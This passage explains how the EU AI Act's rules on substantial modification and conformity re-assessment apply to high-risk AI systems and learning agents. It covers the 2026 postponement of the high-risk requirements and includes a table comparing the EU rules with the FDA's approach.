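The European Union's AI Act covers many more industries. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists it as in force, but some of its most important provisions, which concern "high-risk" systems, don't apply yet. These systems will need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, before they go on the market.

Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. As in the United States,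 a provider can get approval for a range of future changes, but needs a new assessment if the system goes outside that range. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence what the system learns next.

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in sensitive areas, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education and credit assessment. For AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, they will apply from August 2, 2028. The postponement doesn't cover Article 43 itself, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply yet, so the duty to re-assess a modified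 system has no practical effect in December 2026.

Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. It isn't clear how this applies to an agent that learns. Adding notes to a memory that was part of the original design probably leaves the design unchanged. If an agent rewrites its own control code, as MOSS does, that is more likely to count as a design change.

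The Act's wording on continued learning refers to changes in the system and its performance, not to weights, so it could cover a high-risk agent that changes only its memory. The 2026 regulation created a list of codes for the organisations that carry out assessments, with one code for systems that "learn from their environment" and another that includes agentic AI. These codes describe what an organisation is qualified to assess, not when an agent's notes amount to a substantial modification. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring after release, with a voluntary template, by September 2, 2027.

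| | United States, FDA | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Medical devices | High-risk systems in many industries |
| Changes that need no new review | Those in an authorised plan that meet its criteria | Those determined in advance and documented in the first assessment |
| Changes that usually need one | Significant changes outside the plan | Unplanned changes that affect compliance, or a new intended purpose |
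| Status in December 2026 | Law in force, guidance nonbinding | High-risk requirements postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Agents that change only their memory | Possibly, if they are medical devices and the change affects safety or effectiveness | Probably, if they are high-risk, once the requirements apply |

Most coding and office assistants are neither medical devices nor high-risk systems, so neither set of rules would require developers to re-test them as their memories change. Customers who want such tests will have to negotiate them into the contract or run them themselves.
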